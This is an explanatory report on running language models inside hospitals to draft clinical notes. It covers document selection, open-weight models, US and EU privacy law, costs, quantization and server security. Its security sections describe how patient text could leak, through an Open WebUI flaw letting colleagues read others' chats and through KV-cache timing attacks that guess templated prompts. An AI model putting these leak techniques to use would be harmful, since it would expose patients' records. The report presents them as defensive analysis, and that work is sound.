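# Privacy and bias risks of locally run language models for clinical documentation

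## How a language model run inside a hospital writes clinical notes

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Hospitals have begun using these models to draft clinical notes, which here means any text in the patient record that a model may draft or summarize, such as discharge summaries, letters, visit notes and case summaries. The aim is to save time. Some physicians spend more than half of their time in the electronic record, partly because they must enter the same facts in several formats (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*).

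The best-known language models run on their developers' computers, so a hospital that uses one sends patient text to an outside service. A locally run, or on-premise, model runs on servers the hospital controls, so the text can stay inside the hospital's network. Kim, Lee, You and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* that Korean rules require hospitals to keep medical records on servers or clouds inside the country, which excludes foreign services such as ChatGPT.

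### From the record to the signed note

Maria Engel, an invented patient aged 74, spends six days in hospital with pneumonia in her right lung. She takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and because one of her antibiotics strengthens its effect, the ward doctor cuts the dose from 5 mg to 3 mg a day and wants a blood test a week after she goes home. On her last morning in hospital, a junior doctor has to condense her admission note, ward-round entries, chest X-ray report, dozens of laboratory values and the nurses' notes into a page or two for her family doctor.

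A system that drafts clinical notes must first select the right documents, as physicians do when they write notes by hand. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, watched resident physicians do this at a group of five London hospitals. The physicians drew on admission notes, ward-round notes, specialist reviews, operation notes and test results, and found some nursing notes and meeting records less useful. Kim and colleagues describe a system at Severance Hospital in Seoul in which an emergency physician places a "draft creation" order, much as she would order a drug, and the record system sends the relevant records to the model's server. For a visit note, the source may be a recording of the consultation, which speech-recognition software first transcribes.

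The system then places the text in a prompt, the complete input to the model. Engel's prompt would contain a template, the documents in date order, and instructions to write a clinical summary and a follow-up plan using only those documents. At Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a teaching hospital in Brussels, the prompt includes the date, the clinician's name and role, and the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions and medications. It then adds up to 20 documents from the record, totaling at most 50,000 characters.

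Twenty documents fit under that ceiling only if they average 2,500 characters, or roughly 400 words, and a long stay produces far more text than that. The model cannot report anything that the selection drops. During the Brussels pilot, a physician complained that answers left out pathology results, and the cause turned out to be the indexing of those results, which happens outside the model. When a patient's notes were too long for the model to take in at once, the London team split them into five overlapping parts and had the model remove repetition before drafting.

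On the server, the model breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates weights for how relevant each token is to every other. Nakamura, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, compare this mechanism, called attention, to a clinician who reads "fever" in a chart and looks for chills or a raised white-cell count. The model uses these weights to predict the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the draft is complete. The Seoul system sends several prompts that each extract one part of the document, and software combines the outputs into a single draft.

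Suppose Engel's draft is fluent and well organized but puts the pneumonia in the left lung and leaves out the blood test. The wrong lung is a hallucination, a statement that the source does not support, and the missing test is an omission, a relevant fact left out. The junior doctor has to catch both, since the summary becomes part of the record under her name. In the sequence Nakamura and colleagues describe, she checks and corrects the draft, adds findings the model missed, and approves the result before the system files it and logs the approval. They single out left-right mix-ups and confused dosage units as the errors that doctors miss, because smooth prose makes readers less careful. One remedy they propose is to let the doctor click on a sentence to see its source. The Brussels system lists the documents behind each answer, and the doctor can open them within the record.

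Eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, each with one written by a physician and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that both reviewers fully trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. They rejected nine of the model's drafts. The model's drafts scored about the same on correctness as the physicians' summaries, but were shorter and less complete. On this evidence, omissions are a more common problem than errors, and they are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

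The London physicians said they would sign eight of nine test summaries, five of those only after minor changes. Nine cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and the system uses OpenAI's GPT-4 through a private connection to Microsoft's cloud rather than a locally run model. In Seoul, two physicians rated 100 drafts of each document type. Emergency summaries averaged 3.32 out of 4 for whether a doctor could use them unmodified. Pre-anesthesia assessments, which draw on a more scattered history, averaged 2.58, and a sixth of the ratings of their effect on medical decisions were negative.

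### Open weights, and the difference between running and training

A hospital can run a model on its own server only if it can obtain the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output. Developers of open-weight models, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma, gpt-oss and DeepSeek, publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run the models. The "8B" in a model's name stands for eight billion parameters. *Extracting epilepsy‐related information from unstructured clinic letters using large language models*, which tested open-weight models on British clinic letters, notes that more parameters generally allow more complex understanding but require more computing power.

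Saint-Luc runs Qwen3-235B and stores each parameter in one byte, so the parameters alone take up about 235 gigabytes. The hospital bought a server with eight high-end Nvidia chips for $400,000 and shares it among several projects. An 8-billion-parameter model stored the same way needs about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a desktop graphics card. Severance chose a model of that size for speed and cost. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* evaluated only models of up to 24 billion parameters because computing capacity was limited at Lausanne University Hospital, where rules bar cloud services for patient data.

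Running a model does not change its parameters. After drafting Engel's note, the model retains nothing from her record, and it drafts the next patient's note with the same parameters. However, the software around the model may well keep a copy of her prompt.

Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps so that its output moves closer to a set of examples. Unlike running the model to write notes, training puts patient data into the parameters. Hospitals encounter two forms of training. In continued pretraining, the model practices predicting the next word in a large body of raw text, such as years of notes. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples, such as records paired with the summaries that physicians wrote from them. Either can lead to memorization, which means that the model can reproduce text or facts from its training data.

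The Seoul project's developers did continued pretraining outside the hospital, on about 90 gigabytes of medical text and 9 gigabytes of general text, so that other institutions could reuse the result. They then fine-tuned the model on 300 examples for each document type, taken from patient records. Although they had de-identified the examples (removed names and other identifiers), they did the fine-tuning inside the hospital to limit the risk of a leak.

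Retrieval can give a model local knowledge without any training. When a clinician asks a question, the system searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. Saint-Luc does this with the patient's record, letters from other Brussels providers, hospital procedures and medical literature. For the literature, the model writes a search query, receives a list of titles, picks three, and answers using their text. The hospital searches a local copy of the literature because a query sent to a public search engine could reveal patient details outside the hospital.

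Retrieved documents also keep their access rules. The Brussels assistant can fetch only the parts of the record that the clinician using it may already open. A model's parameters have no such rules, so anything they retain from training is available to everyone who uses the model.

*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* compared fine-tuning with prompting on German-language notes at a Swiss hospital, using three open-weight models. A fine-tuned Mixtral 8×7B, the smallest of the three, did best on every kind of evaluation, ahead of larger models prompted with instructions or four examples. A hospital with modest hardware may therefore get its best notes by fine-tuning, even though this puts patient data into the model. The physicians who graded the notes often disagreed with one another, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

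### What privacy and bias mean for a generated note

Privacy depends on where information about a person ends up, and keeping outsiders off the server is only part of protecting it. Suppose a nurse records that Engel's daughter, who will look after her at home, is recovering from alcohol dependence, because the ward needs to know this to plan the discharge. If the model copies the line into the summary, it goes to the family doctor and perhaps to a home-care agency without the daughter's consent, even though everyone who handled the text had permission to do so. This is a contextual leak, which means information is written into a note where it does not belong. A locally run model can produce one as easily as an outside service can.

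Bias means that a model writes differently about patients because of a trait such as sex, age or ethnicity, when the clinical facts are the same. Suppose the hospital ran Maria Engel's record a second time, changing only her name to Mario and the pronouns to male. The model writes in Mario's summary that he can no longer climb the stairs to his flat, but leaves this out of Maria's, so the family doctor arranges help at home only for Mario. A physician checking Maria's draft against the record might notice the gap but would take it for an ordinary omission, because the pattern shows only when someone compares the two versions, or many like them.

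### How widely hospitals use these systems

The Brussels hospital has published one of the fuller accounts of a locally run model in daily use. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, it opened the assistant, which is integrated into the Epic record system, to physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people started 14,910 conversations, or about 94 a day and 14 to 15 per user. Of these users, 54.6% returned at least weekly.

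Users most often searched for specific information, which made up 36.8% of conversations. Summaries made up 26.5% and note writing 20.7%, or 3,086 conversations. Griot and colleagues measured adoption and chose not to measure time savings or patient outcomes. Their data also give little indication of the quality of the answers, because users rated fewer than 1% of them, 90 favorably and 100 unfavorably. The hospital concluded that it could not rely on voluntary ratings to supervise the system.

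The fastest recorded spread of these models has been in China. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its open-weight R1 model in January 2025, and the first leading hospital announced its deployment on 10 February. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and official WeChat accounts of the country's top 100 hospitals up to late June and found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals.

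| What the hospitals announced | Deployments (of 58) |
|---|---|
| Private deployment | 37 |
| Use for clinical documentation | 29 |
| An assessment before deployment | 21 |
| Results of that assessment | 13 |
| An evaluation of fairness | 0 |

In this survey, fairness means how equitable the model's output is across patient groups. Of the 13 deployments with published results, 12 have an accuracy figure and one has a response time. The claimed accuracy for documentation tasks ranged from 90% to 97.5%, but no hospital described its test data or method, so outsiders cannot tell what those percentages measure.

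The survey covers only what hospitals chose to announce. A hospital may have tested for fairness without publishing the result, so the zero in the table shows only that no hospital disclosed such a test. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think most hospitals skipped a thorough assessment because they deployed the model within weeks of its release. That inference is reasonable but unconfirmed. The 21 deployments that did not state where the model runs could be running it inside the hospital or elsewhere. The survey also leaves out hospitals outside the top 100, and an announcement does not show that anyone uses the system.

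Smaller hospitals also seem to run the model on their own servers. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, looked at the 20 top-ranked hospitals and ten others of various levels in the first two months after the model's release. Fourteen of the top 20 reported local deployment, and six did not say how they deployed it. All ten of the others ran the model locally, most of them using reduced versions with 32 or 70 billion parameters instead of the full 671 billion. The study picked early adopters for the second group, so it shows how such hospitals install the model but not how many have done so.

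Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 Chinese institutions for *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*. Some 43.3% said that their institution had deployed DeepSeek, with a higher share in the east (47.6%) than in the west (23.1%). Yet 80.4% had never used it for clinical documentation. Even if everyone who had used it for this purpose worked at an institution that had deployed it, at least half of the respondents with access had not. The respondents came through professional networks and online platforms for clinicians and were probably more interested in the technology than most, so the true share of users may be lower.

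## Choosing between a hospital server and an outside service

The Chinese hospitals that disclosed where they run DeepSeek had all installed it privately, but a hospital that wants drafted notes has several options. It can buy its own server, share one with other hospitals, rent a private area in a commercial cloud, or subscribe to a vendor's finished product. The choice determines who can read Maria Engel's record, which courts can demand it, and who is responsible to her if it leaks.

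### Who handles the text

| Where the model runs | Who can read the text | Whom a court can order to hand it over | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own server | Authorized staff, and any contractor who maintains the machine | The hospital | The hospital |
| Shared regional or national server | The same people, plus the operator's administrators | The hospital and the operator | The hospital, and the operator for its own failures |
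| Private area in a commercial cloud | Hospital staff, plus the provider's staff as far as contract and settings allow | The hospital and the provider, including under the law of the provider's home country | The hospital, and the provider for its own failures |
| Vendor's finished product | Hospital staff, the vendor, and often the companies that supply its servers and its model | Every company that holds a copy | The hospital, and each company for its own failures |

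Hospitals that share a server split the cost of the hardware and the staff who run it, but administrators who work for another organization can then open Engel's record. A private cloud area is a group of a provider's computers that only the customer can reach. The London hospitals that Carenzo and colleagues studied used GPT-4 in such an area.

Finished products spread fastest because the hospital has almost nothing to build. On a single day in January 2025, a US health system gave more than 2,400 clinicians a scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the note (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026, *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*). A group of 14 US hospitals is giving 6,000 clinicians access to a scribe from Heidi, an Australian company, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Beth Israel Lahey Health taps Heidi for system-wide AI scribe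 rollout*.

A system described as "on-premises" may still run in a cloud. Berta is an open-source scribe that can run entirely on a hospital's machines with an open-weight model. Vaid, Weldon and colleagues (2026) report in *Berta* that 198 emergency physicians at 105 facilities in the Canadian province of Alberta used it for 22,148 sessions over eight months. Those physicians used a closed-source adaptation, which ran on the platform of the US data company Snowflake and wrote notes with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a private cloud. Vaid and colleagues call the platform "on-premises" and state that no audio or text left the health authority's firewall. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2024) describes the same system as using Snowflake's cloud services, which spared the authority a costly computing setup. The Alberta results therefore apply to a private cloud area shared by the whole province, and they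 show little about how well Berta works with a locally run model.

### What US law requires

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets a hospital send identifiable patient data to an outside company once the two have signed a business associate agreement. The federal health department confirmed in 2016 that this covers cloud services. The agreement must set out how the company may use the data and require it to protect them (Hunton, *HHS Releases Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*). The same duties apply to subcontractors, so a cloud company that hosts a vendor's scribe is itself a business associate (Mintz, *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*, 2016). The cloud provider is liable to the hospital under the contract and directly under the HIPAA rules (Stinson, *HHS Publishes New Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*). After a breach, the company must inform the hospital,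 and the hospital must make sure the patients are told.

Encryption does not remove these duties. HIPAA applies even to a provider that cannot read the encrypted records it stores, according to Hogan Lovells' *New HHS Guidance Makes Clear HIPAA Applies in the Cloud*. A model needs readable text, so the computer running it holds Engel's record unencrypted in memory while it works, unless the provider uses special hardware that hides the memory from its own staff.

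A hospital that wants to forbid training on its notes should closely read the permitted uses in its agreement with an outside service. If the agreement lets the company de-identify the notes, HIPAA no longer covers the de-identified notes, and the company may train a model on them.

The health department published a revised Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, with a compliance date of 19 July 2027. Hellman (2026), in *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, explains that a hospital has a grace period in which it can leave an agreement unchanged if the agreement complied with HIPAA before 19 November 2026. The grace period lasts until the hospital renews or modifies the agreement on or after 19 July 2027, or until 18 January 2028, whichever comes first. A hospital loses the grace period if it renews or modifies the agreement between 19 January and 19 July 2027, for example by adding a note-drafting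 service that spring.

Final action on the proposed overhaul of the HIPAA Security Rule is now projected for July 2027 instead of May 2026. As drafted, the overhaul would require revised agreements and, at least once a year, written proof that each business associate has certain safeguards in place (McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*). The existing rule remains fully enforceable in the meantime (Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*).

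### What European law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the hospital is the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. An outside service that works on its behalf is a processor. Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor acts only on the hospital's documented instructions, engages no subcontractor without the hospital's authorization, and deletes or returns the data when the service ends. A processor that trains its own model on the notes for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. A processor must report a breach to the hospital without undue delay, and the hospital normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. Patients can claim compensation from either party, though a processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or the hospital's instructions.

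Further rules apply when data leave the European Economic Area, and access from outside the area can count as a transfer. To send data to US companies, a hospital can rely on the Data Privacy Framework, which the European Commission approved in July 2023, if those companies have joined it. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, so a hospital should check the status of the appeal before signing a contract and include a fallback clause.

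Storing patient data in Frankfurt does not fully protect it from US orders if the provider is American. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it, when they receive a valid order. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order is not enough to justify handing data over unless an international agreement supports it. The provider could then face two conflicting duties, and the hospital might never learn of the order. A hospital that runs its own server receives such demands itself and can contest them in its own courts.

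Medical secrecy is a separate obligation that binds the doctor personally. If Engel's hospital is in Germany, Section 203 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence for the doctor to disclose a patient's secrets. The doctor may share them with outside service providers as far as their work requires, but must bind the providers to secrecy. Since July 2024, German social law has also required cloud services that process health data to have a security attestation known as C5, and has restricted where they may process the data.

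Hospital policy can be stricter than the law. *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (Carra, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lausanne University Hospital requires staff to de-identify patient data before sending them out. The paper links this rule to the GDPR, although the GDPR lets a processor handle identifiable data under a proper contract. The rule is hard to follow because no tool finds every identifier. In one release of chest X-ray reports, up to 30 people checked more than 850,000 text fields by hand, an average of at least 28,000 each. For a discharge summary that a doctor needs the same morning, manual checking would take more time than the draft saves.

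### The case for each

Advocates of the hospital server value control above price. Grünig, Kriebel, Varghese and colleagues, who run a model at the university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, think institutions may accept higher costs "to ensure data sovereignty and independence from external providers" (*Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, 2026). If the text never leaves the hospital, the hospital needs no transfer agreement, and there is no outside provider that a foreign court could order to hand it over. Vaid and colleagues also warn of lock-in, where a vendor raises prices or ends the service once the hospital depends on it.

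A downloaded model also stays the same until the hospital replaces it, so the hospital can rely for longer on the results of its tests for omissions and bias. Carenzo and colleagues warn that a vendor's version changes could affect reliability and safety. A hospital with its own server pays no fee per note and can keep using the model when the internet connection fails. If it has only one server, though, it has no backup when that server breaks down.

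A hospital can use the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic only through an outside service, because these companies do not release the parameters needed to install them. Grünig and colleagues concede that a single university hospital cannot compete with the server infrastructure of a company like OpenAI. Large providers also employ security teams that watch their systems day and night, while a hospital that runs its own server must find people to patch and monitor it.

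Advocates of outside services also point to contracts that forbid retention and training. Grünig and colleagues object that ChatGPT and many similar tools train on what users type, but that concern applies more to consumer accounts than to business contracts. In London, Microsoft's service processed the prompts only to produce the summaries, and nobody trained the underlying model on them. Contracts need a separate clause on retention, because a provider that doesn't train on prompts can still store them for weeks.

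Outside services have inconveniences too. The content filter on the London hospitals' service blocked prompts with language it classed as violent, so the team had to configure a custom filter to process those records. The service also limited use to 80,000 tokens a minute, which is less than the longest prompt the model accepts.

### What the tests show about quality

The studies that hospitals can draw on tested models that their developers have since superseded.

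| Where | Models tested, with release dates | Later models from the same developers |
|---|---|---|
| Lausanne | Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024), Falcon3 10B and Phi-4 14B (December 2024), Mistral Small 24B (January 2025), and two medical versions of Llama and Phi | Llama 4 (April 2025), Mistral Small 3.2 (June 2025) |
| Magdeburg | Llama 3.2-Vision 90B (September 2024) | Llama 4 (April 2025) |
| US benchmark on the MIMIC-IV records | 16 models, from GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) to Qwen3 (April 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) |
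| London | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) |
| Aarau, Switzerland | Mixtral 8×7B (December 2023), Mixtral 8×22B (April 2024), Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025), Llama 4 (April 2025) |

*"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a study from Lausanne, reports the least encouraging results for the hospital server. Researchers gave six small models seven tasks on French-language records. In one task, they hid two sentences in discharge letters, stating that a dinosaur is called Jackson and that Jackson is purple, and asked for the dinosaur's color. Llama 3.1 scored 99.8%, so a small model can find a fact in a long letter. But summaries of discharge letters scored at most 0.169 on a 0-to-1 measure of shared wording with a reference text, and clinicians rated the patient-friendly versions between dissatisfied and neutral.

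The models also did badly at spotting names, addresses and other identifiers. The best scored 0.34 out of 1, while a much smaller program that the hospital had trained for that task scored 0.94. A hospital that hopes to de-identify notes before sending them to an outside service should therefore not expect a small general model to do it.

These results may understate what a locally run model can do. The researchers gave the models instructions but no examples or fine-tuning, and the wording score for summaries penalizes good paraphrases. They also did not run an outside service on the same letters, so the study is not evidence that a stronger model would have done better.

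*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* tested how much examples and fine-tuning improve a model's notes at the Cantonal Hospital Aarau. Nine physicians rated notes on a scale from 9 to 45. Mixtral 8×7B had a median of 28 with instructions alone, 32 with four examples in the prompt, and 33 after fine-tuning on between 1,028 and 1,920 past notes for each type of case. Adding examples therefore achieved most of the gain without changing the model's parameters. Notes on simple cases scored 3 points higher than notes on complex ones. Four other doctors tried to tell the fine-tuned model's notes from human ones and were right 51.7% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. This shows that the model had learned the hospital's writing style, but it doesn't establish that the notes were accurate.

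The London summaries depended just as much on preparation, even with an outside service. Physicians refused to sign 20 of 43 drafts in the first round of development. After the team removed less useful documents and revised the prompt, physicians refused 7 of 39, though they could now also choose "yes, with minor changes." In the final test, they judged the clinical summary accurate in seven of nine drafts.

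Only one of these studies compared locally run models with outside services. Naemi and Sahafi (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization*, had 16 models summarize 30,000 de-identified notes from a Boston hospital. Summaries in the models' own words all scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on BERTScore, which measures closeness of meaning to a reference text. Gemma 3 27B, which ran on a single processor, scored 0.835, and GPT-4o scored 0.810. When the models had to stay close to the original wording, GPT-4o scored 0.841 and Gemma scored 0.832.

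Differences this small give a hospital little reason to prefer either option. Clinicians helped write the prompts but did not grade the summaries, and an automatic score can rate a note highly even if it names the wrong lung. The notes averaged 1,602 words, far shorter than the record of a long stay. It is plausible that outside services write better clinical notes, but none of these studies had clinicians compare the two on the same records.

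The Magdeburg survey measures users' acceptance of the system rather than its quality. Of 322 registered users, 91 completed the survey, and 40 said the system saved them at least half an hour a week. Twelve complained of false answers, such as invented references. Only 27 respondents worked in health care, and respondents were probably more enthusiastic than average.

### What each option costs

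Grünig and colleagues estimate that their server costs about €150 per million tokens, compared with €10 to €15 for text generated by an outside service. They assume the server runs for two years, 12 hours each working day, at 25.3 tokens a second. That is about 1.1 million tokens a day, or some 550 million over two years, which implies a total cost near €82,000. The cost per token would double if the server stood idle for half of those hours, and would fall if it handled several requests at once. The estimate excludes maintenance, upgrades and security patches.

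Naemi and Sahafi list locally run models as free, but this counts only the license. GPT-4o cost them $0.015 a note. If Engel's hospital discharged 100 patients a day and its records were five times as long as Naemi and Sahafi's, GPT-4o would cost it about $0.075 a note, or $2,700 a year. At that price, the $400,000 that the Brussels hospital paid for its server would cover over five million notes. Drafting notes alone cannot justify the cost of such a server, so the hospital would need other uses for it.

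Finished products cost far more than the model inside them. Vaid and colleagues report that commercial scribes cost $99 to $600 per physician per month, and the Alberta system less than $30. Alberta plans to extend its system to 850 physicians, which would cost less than $306,000 a year, compared with about $1 million to $6 million for commercial scribes. The $30 covers servers, tokens and storage but not the staff who built the system and keep it running. Physicians using the Alberta system must also paste each note into the record by hand.

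### Sizing the server

A model's parameters must fit in the memory of the server's processors. To find the space they need in gigabytes, multiply the billions of parameters by the number of bits that store each one, and divide by eight. A server with eight 80 GB processors has 640 GB. The full DeepSeek-R1 model has 671 billion parameters:

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the parameters | Fits in 640 GB? |
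|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,342 GB | No |
| 8 | 671 GB | No, by 31 GB |
| 4 | about 336 GB | Yes, with about 304 GB to spare |

The server needs the spare memory to hold the prompts it is working on. At 16 bits, the parameters alone would fill 17 processors, which would require three such servers. DeepSeek distributes the model mostly in 8-bit form, so using 16 bits would add cost without adding precision.

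A model runs drastically slower when the processor is short of memory. Naemi and Sahafi ran a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on one 40 GB processor and waited about 12 minutes for each note, compared with 25 seconds on a cloud platform. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 35 GB, so the software probably moved part of the work to slower memory. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma took 22 seconds on the same machine. In Lausanne, the old processors could not use the 16-bit format of some models, so the researchers had to store these at 32 bits. At that size, Mistral Small needs 96 GB, more than the 72 GB the three processors had in total.

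Published hardware estimates depend heavily on how many bits are used to store each parameter. Carra and colleagues estimate that a 65-billion-parameter model might need four 80 GB processors, costing at least $60,000. That is consistent with storing the parameters at 32 bits, which takes 260 GB. At 16 bits they take 130 GB and fit on two processors, and at 4 bits they fit on one.

Shrinking a model in this way, called quantization, means rounding its parameters. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, but four bits can represent only 16. The software sorts the parameters into small groups, stores a scale for each group, and rounds every parameter to the nearest of the 16 levels on that scale. The rounding slightly changes the probabilities from which the model picks the next token. Usually the most likely token stays the same, and so does the text. The risk is that rounding changes the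 choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. If the record mentions both 5 mg and 3 mg of warfarin, a small shift could put Engel's old dose into her summary. Rounding may affect rare drug names and local abbreviations more than common words, because the model's predictions for them are already less certain.

None of these studies measured the loss. The Lausanne researchers excluded larger shrunken models to avoid confounding their comparison, and the Aarau hospital ran every model at 4 bits. A hospital can measure the loss by drafting notes from the same records at 8 bits and at 4 bits, then having clinicians check the doses, dates and follow-up plans without knowing which version they are reading. The test can run on rented hardware if necessary, with de-identified text.

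A distilled model is a smaller model trained on a larger one's output, which is different from a shrunken version of the larger model itself. The 70-billion-parameter "DeepSeek" that many Chinese hospitals installed is Meta's Llama, retrained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Test results for the full DeepSeek-R1 do not apply to it, so a hospital should ask its supplier whether it is getting a shrunken model or a distilled one.

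## Securing the server and the data stored around the model

Every drafting request sent to a local model still passes through a chat program, a web server, log files and monitoring software, any of which can keep a copy. Running the model locally also does not stop a colleague from opening someone else's conversation, fix flaws in the software that runs the model, or protect a server that a technician has exposed to the internet by mistake.

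University Hospital Bonn has published an unusually complete security design for a locally run model that now serves more than 10,000 employees. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) warn that the hospital itself must protect chat histories, prompts and server logs with access controls and deletion rules. A hospital therefore needs an inventory of these records before it can decide how to protect them.

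### Where patient text comes to rest

| Place | Who could see the text | How a leak would show | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on their way to the model | Anyone who can read traffic on that part of the network | Often no trace; perhaps an unknown device on the network | Encryption between all components, a separate network |
| Chat histories | The user, the chat program's administrators, anyone who exploits a flaw in it | One account opening another account's chat | Ownership checks, early deletion |
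| Server logs | Server administrators, support firms that receive log files | Patient names in a search of the logs | Logging accounts and times without the text |
| Monitoring tools | IT staff with access to the dashboards | Patient text inside an error report | Collecting only counts and response times |
| Retrieval indexes | Anyone whose search skips the access check, anyone who copies the files | An answer based on a record the user may not open | An access check at every search, encryption |
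| Processor memory and caches | Administrators, malicious code on the server, indirectly other users | Usually no trace; perhaps bursts of near-identical requests | Separate caches for separate users, prompt updates |
| Backups | Backup administrators, the storage company | A copy or restore that nobody ordered | Encryption, a fixed expiry date |
| Administrators' accounts | The account holder, or a thief with the password | Bulk exports, logins at odd hours | Few accounts, a second login factor, logs that administrators cannot edit |

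These copies are kept for different lengths of time. Bonn deletes chats after at most 30 days. If a hospital with the same rule keeps its backups for 90 days, a backup made just before deletion will still contain Engel's prompt until about day 120. A hospital that promises patients deletion within 30 days has to fit both periods into those 30 days.

The hospital needs logs to find out who read what, but logs that contain whole prompts become a second patient record with weaker access rules. Recording the user, the patient number and the time is usually enough to investigate misuse. The documentation for Open WebUI, the chat program that Bonn uses, describes settings for how much the audit log records and where the log goes. Technicians may also save the contents of a server's memory to trace a fault. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun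 and colleagues, 2026) points out that such debugging can expose entire clinical conversations.

Administrators of a chat program often have more access than clinicians realize. The chat program Open WebUI is designed to let administrators read ordinary users' chats, according to *CVE-2024-7040*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. The entry describes a flaw in version 0.3.8 that let administrators read each other's chats too. Administrators can also export data by default, according to Open WebUI's *Environment Variable Configuration*. A hospital can switch off data export, and it can keep the people who run the server from also holding administrator accounts in the chat program.

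### Leaks between colleagues

Every conversation in Open WebUI has an identifier that appears in the browser's address bar. Until version 0.9.0, released in April 2026, a signed-in user who knew the identifier of another person's conversation could continue that conversation and read it (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2726*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software). Identifiers are hard to guess, but they can appear in copied links, browser histories and web-server logs. Bonn's pilot took place nine months before the fix, and network isolation would not have stopped a signed-in colleague from using this flaw.

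The shared cache is a less obvious leak. A model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word. vLLM, the serving software at Bonn, keeps the results in the processors' memory and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same text. It divides each prompt into blocks and labels each block with a code computed from its text and all the text before it, so a new prompt can reuse blocks only up to the point where it first differs from the old one. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, finished blocks stay in memory until the software needs the space, and it removes the least recently used first. On a quiet night, parts of Engel's record could remain there for hours.

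Reusing a cached prompt makes the reply start sooner, and other users can measure the difference. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed a 7-billion-parameter model on a prompt of 2,119 tokens. The first word of the reply took 149.6 milliseconds when the model processed the prompt from scratch and 32.8 milliseconds when the prompt was cached. Someone who can send prompts directly to the server might therefore find out whether a colleague recently sent the same text.

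Recovering unknown free text this way is practically impossible in current versions of vLLM, because the person would have to guess 16 tokens at once. Hospital prompts are more vulnerable because they follow a fixed template that many employees know. Only a name or a number is uncertain, and checking each guess takes one request. A match would reveal that the model had recently processed a record under Engel's name but not what the record contained, though on a psychiatric or fertility ward even the record's existence is sensitive.

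Researchers disagree about how well the timing works in practice. The usual measure is the chance that a cached prompt comes out faster than an uncached one, so 50% is no better than guessing. vLLM's *Security* cites research that found 99% for matching text only eight tokens long. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) reports 65.0% on a live server with real users under ordinary traffic. The figure fell to 53.1% when added requests overlapped about 61% of the measuring time, then rose to 57.4% under constant load.

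Abu Bakar concludes that tests on a quiet system overstate the danger, but does not consider heavy traffic a defense. In a second setup, with the model spread over two machines, load cut the signal by 85%, but the remaining signal was more than twice as strong as on the busy single machine. Hospital servers may also be quieter than the test system; at most two requests ran at once in Bonn's pilot.

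vLLM's remedy is a setting called a cache salt, a secret value that the software mixes into the label of the first block so that only requests with the same value can share blocks. vLLM considers it unnecessary when a server has a single tenant. A hospital is one organization, but its employees do not all have the right to see the same patients, so it should treat them as separate tenants. One value per user is the strictest choice, and one per ward works if everyone on the ward may open the same records. The drafting program should generate the values at random, because a colleague could guess a user name or staff number.

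The salt slows the server only slightly. The server has to process the shared template again for each user's first request, which would have taken about 117 milliseconds in Addagada's test and would take longer with a larger model. Addagada proposes starting the separation where the patient's text begins, and calculates that this would keep an estimated 93% of the cache's benefit. However, vLLM's existing setting can only separate prompts from the first block onward.

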